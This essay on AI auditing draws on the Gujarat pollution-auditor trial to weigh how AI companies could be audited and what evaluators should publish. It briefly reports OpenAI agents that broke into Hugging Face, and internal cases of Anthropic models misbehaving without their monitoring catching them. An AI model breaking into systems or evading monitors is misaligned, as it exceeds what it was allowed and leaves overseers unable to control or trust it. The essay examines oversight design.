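Outside scientists also have different incentives from a company's employees. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from faster progress. Cotra expects that if they helped write safety standards, those standards would balance safety and speed differently. They currently know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much.

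Cotra works at METR, which would benefit from greater demand for outside investigations. But her proposal would also reduce METR's influence somewhat, because readers who can examine the evidence need METR's opinion less. She accepts that full openness is impossible. In its report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can.

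METR's November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of this standard. The two cases differ in what publication would reveal. Cotra argues that companies learn from one another mainly through publication, because the law and social pressure make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately. Spreading methods of monitoring or alignment training this way is an advantage, but spreading methods of speeding up AI research is the harm that Anthropic said its redactions were meant to prevent.

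The terms for evaluators could reflect that difference. A company has a reasonable case for withholding details that would help others build more powerful models, but a much weaker one for withholding examples of its own models misbehaving or of its monitoring failing to catch them. The internal examples that worried Jurkovic and colleagues in October appear to belong to the second group. Publishing them could embarrass Anthropic, and some might need technical details removed. But publication would let other scientists judge how serious the weaknesses were and help other companies check their own systems for them.

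## The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat and the hiring of AI auditors

METR takes no payment from the AI companies it examines, but in most industries companies choose and pay their own auditors. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories can no longer do so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors were much more honest about pollution once someone else assigned them, paid them and checked their work. In 2026 six AI companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors, apparently on terms closer to those that had failed in Gujarat.

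### How factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The court then ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

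The system had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At such prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

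### What the researchers changed

The researchers identified 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and included all of them in the trial. They randomly assigned 233 to a new auditing system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the usual one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
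| Fee | The plant negotiates it | A fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
| Rechecking | Very little | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The engineers came from colleges that never audited plants of this kind, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. They usually measured the same pollutants as the auditor, at the same place and within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

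Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked plants in the usual system without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

### False readings and actual pollution

In the usual system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers'. By the researchers' figures for biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a gap of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30, at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment.

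The results for airborne particles show how auditors cheated. They reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, apparently because making up a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

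Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers found it. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. It also cut the average gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings by about 70%. Some auditors still cheated under the new system, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

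In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported differently depending on who had assigned and paid them. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply due to better auditors moving to the new one. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, but the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing audits barely changed the result on false reports of compliance.

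The evidence that the plants themselves became cleaner is weaker. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the small difference in air pollution could easily be due to chance. The overall figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, describes a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants", which could lead readers to think the air clearly improved too.

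The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties probably explain this, since they gave the owners of those plants the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was under one and a half times the limit.

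### What the trial cannot show

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from rechecking.

Two findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, after falling through most of the first year. Auditors in the usual system also became more accurate after engineers rechecked one of their plants.

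Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. With only a higher fee, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Rechecking would have less effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would help little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

The trial also lasted only two years. The engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors, but Gujarat did not keep the whole package long enough to test this. The board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 but needed the court's permission, and the new rules took effect in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. In 2019 board officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official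 told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions.

3ie helped fund the trial, so it had an interest in showing that the results had changed policy, but it openly reported that rechecking was missing. J-PAL writes that the board expanded the tested reforms across the state and does not mention the missing rechecking. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but had not changed their rules by 2019.

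### What six AI companies promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

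The Accord gave no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

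The pledges are voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The White House has not said who will choose and pay the auditors. But its statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits each company to "hire" one, which normally means that the company does both. If so, these auditors will have the same basic reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. They will also have less to measure against at first, because the companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

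The published terms do not require the auditors' findings to be made public. The auditors report to the board committee, so a company could keep a critical report private. The companies also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The task itself is unclear, because under the Accord the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work, but the December statement refers to hiring one "to monitor model safety", which could mean examining the models directly.

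Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For instance, an auditor might have helped design the controls it examines, or might accept a scope that leaves out major risks. Anthropic's existing arrangements show how much the terms can vary, since it pays Accenture but not METR.

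Desai is an interested party because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These measures would probably bring work to firms like Schellman and would leave developers free to choose and pay their auditors. Desai's interest does not make the recommendations wrong, and auditors do need to be qualified. But Gujarat already required qualifications and regular certification, and its auditors still invented readings.

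### Why an AI audit is harder to check

An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same pipe ten days later and take another sample. Some of the evidence in an AI audit allows a similar check. A second auditor could rerun a benchmark, count the failures in a random sample of a company's logs, or test whether a monitoring system covers all the activity it is supposed to. Unannounced requests would help, since plants in Gujarat knew the dates of audit visits beforehand and had a chance to run more cleanly on those days.

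A judgement about catastrophic risk is hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%. The second estimate is 20 times higher, but a year without a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance under the first and a 98% chance under the second. Such a year would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and a company could not wait for enough of them to settle the question.

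The Gujarat trial's practice of paying auditors for accuracy is difficult to copy in AI auditing. A regulator could pay auditors for measurements that a second team confirms. But if it also paid them for reaching the same overall judgement as the second team, they would have a reason to guess what that team would say, and an auditor who noticed an unusual danger might lose money by reporting it.

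Random assignment would also offer less protection in AI, because few organisations can evaluate an advanced model, whereas Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms working in the two regions. An evaluator who annoyed a developer could expect to be assigned to the same company again soon. New auditors also need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields.

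The clustering below the limit was also easy to see in Gujarat because there were hundreds of readings. With six AI companies and a handful of models a year, one result just under a threshold proves very little. Anthropic's private estimate that AI had sped up its research by slightly less than a factor of two may have been honest, but nobody could tell from the number alone.

The trial is therefore indirect evidence about AI auditors, so a panel using GRADE would probably lower its rating of the evidence. But the basic incentive problem also arises outside pollution auditing. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first had more business at stake. That study was not randomised, but its result fits the pattern in Gujarat.

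### Four proposed remedies

Several reforms would reduce AI companies' control over their auditors, but each copies at most a small part of what the researchers tested.

| Proposal | Part of the Gujarat package it copies | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification organisations | None of the four; Gujarat's usual system already had licensing | Developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them |
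| Compulsory liability insurance | A financial reward for accuracy | The insurer does not bear losses above the policy's limit |
| Pooled funding | Payment from a central pool | Developers could still look for a lenient assessor |
| Statutory audits | None of the four; audits were already compulsory in both groups | A legal duty to have an audit does not make the auditor honest |

Under the licensed verification organisation model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster than lawmakers can change the law. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed one version of the idea. The policy writer Dean Ball developed another, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

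Lawmakers have begun to act on it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the position as of September 2026:

- **Congress:** The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed organisations that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters may have to introduce it again.
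- **Connecticut:** A law enacted in the spring created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five organisations. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.
- **California:** SB 813 would have let certified developers earn protection from some lawsuits, but it failed.
- **Virginia:** The state has told a commission to study the idea.

A government could threaten to withdraw a lenient organisation's licence. Gujarat's board had the same power over its auditors, but the threat had little effect while nobody was repeating their measurements. Licensing would be more convincing if the government also assigned the organisations to developers and paid a second organisation to recheck a sample of the work. Connecticut's small pilot would be a good place to try this, since the state will already have a list of approved organisations.

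AI Frontiers proposes replacing the hired certifier with compulsory liability insurance, so that the company assessing the risk has its own money at stake. An insurer that underestimates the danger collects too little in premiums and later has to pay claims, so it has reason to investigate carefully and charge reckless developers more, even though developers are its customers.

This works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. Take an invented policy that pays out at most $1 billion, and suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost society $1 trillion. The expected yearly losses are:

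- For the insurer: $1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million
- For society: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

The insurer would have little financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on preventing the disaster, although prevention would be worth a thousand times as much to everyone. A higher limit would narrow the gap, but an insurer cannot pay out more than it has. It would also have no record of past catastrophes to use in setting the premium. In Gujarat, engineers could expose an auditor's mistake within weeks, while an insurer could collect premiums for years before learning that it had badly misjudged a risk.

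Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the assessors, an option Anthropic favours. This would stop a company from withholding a fee because it disliked a report. But if the company still chose its assessor, assessors who wanted more work would have a reason to please it. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about a central pool without random assignment.

If the companies that pay into the fund also controlled it, they could favour assessors who were convenient for the whole industry. In the trial, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, so the plants had no influence over either. An AI fund could come closer to this with a compulsory levy and a board that no developer appoints. The fee would need to cover the cost of the work, which for a large developer would be far more than $900.

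A law could require every large developer to have an audit, which would cover companies that never signed the Accord and stop signatories from dropping out. It could also set the auditor's qualifications, guarantee access to evidence and require publication. The FRONTIER Act would combine a legal duty with licensed organisations.

Financial auditing shows the limits of a legal requirement. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act placed the auditors of US public companies under a body that decides who may do the work, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies still hire their own auditors.

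A statute could nevertheless require a government body to receive auditors' reports and act on them, which the other three proposals do not. The worst polluters in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator could shut them down once it had an honest report. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds a serious danger can tell the company's board, but no government body has to receive the report or act on it.

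The six companies could still improve on the Accord without waiting for a law. They could pay auditors a fixed fee through a common fund, let an outside body pick each auditor from a list of qualified firms, and have a second firm repeat a random sample of the measurements. They would have the most reason to leave out the rechecking, as Gujarat did, because it costs extra and can embarrass both the auditor and the company. Without it, the public would have little way to tell whether an auditor had invented its results.
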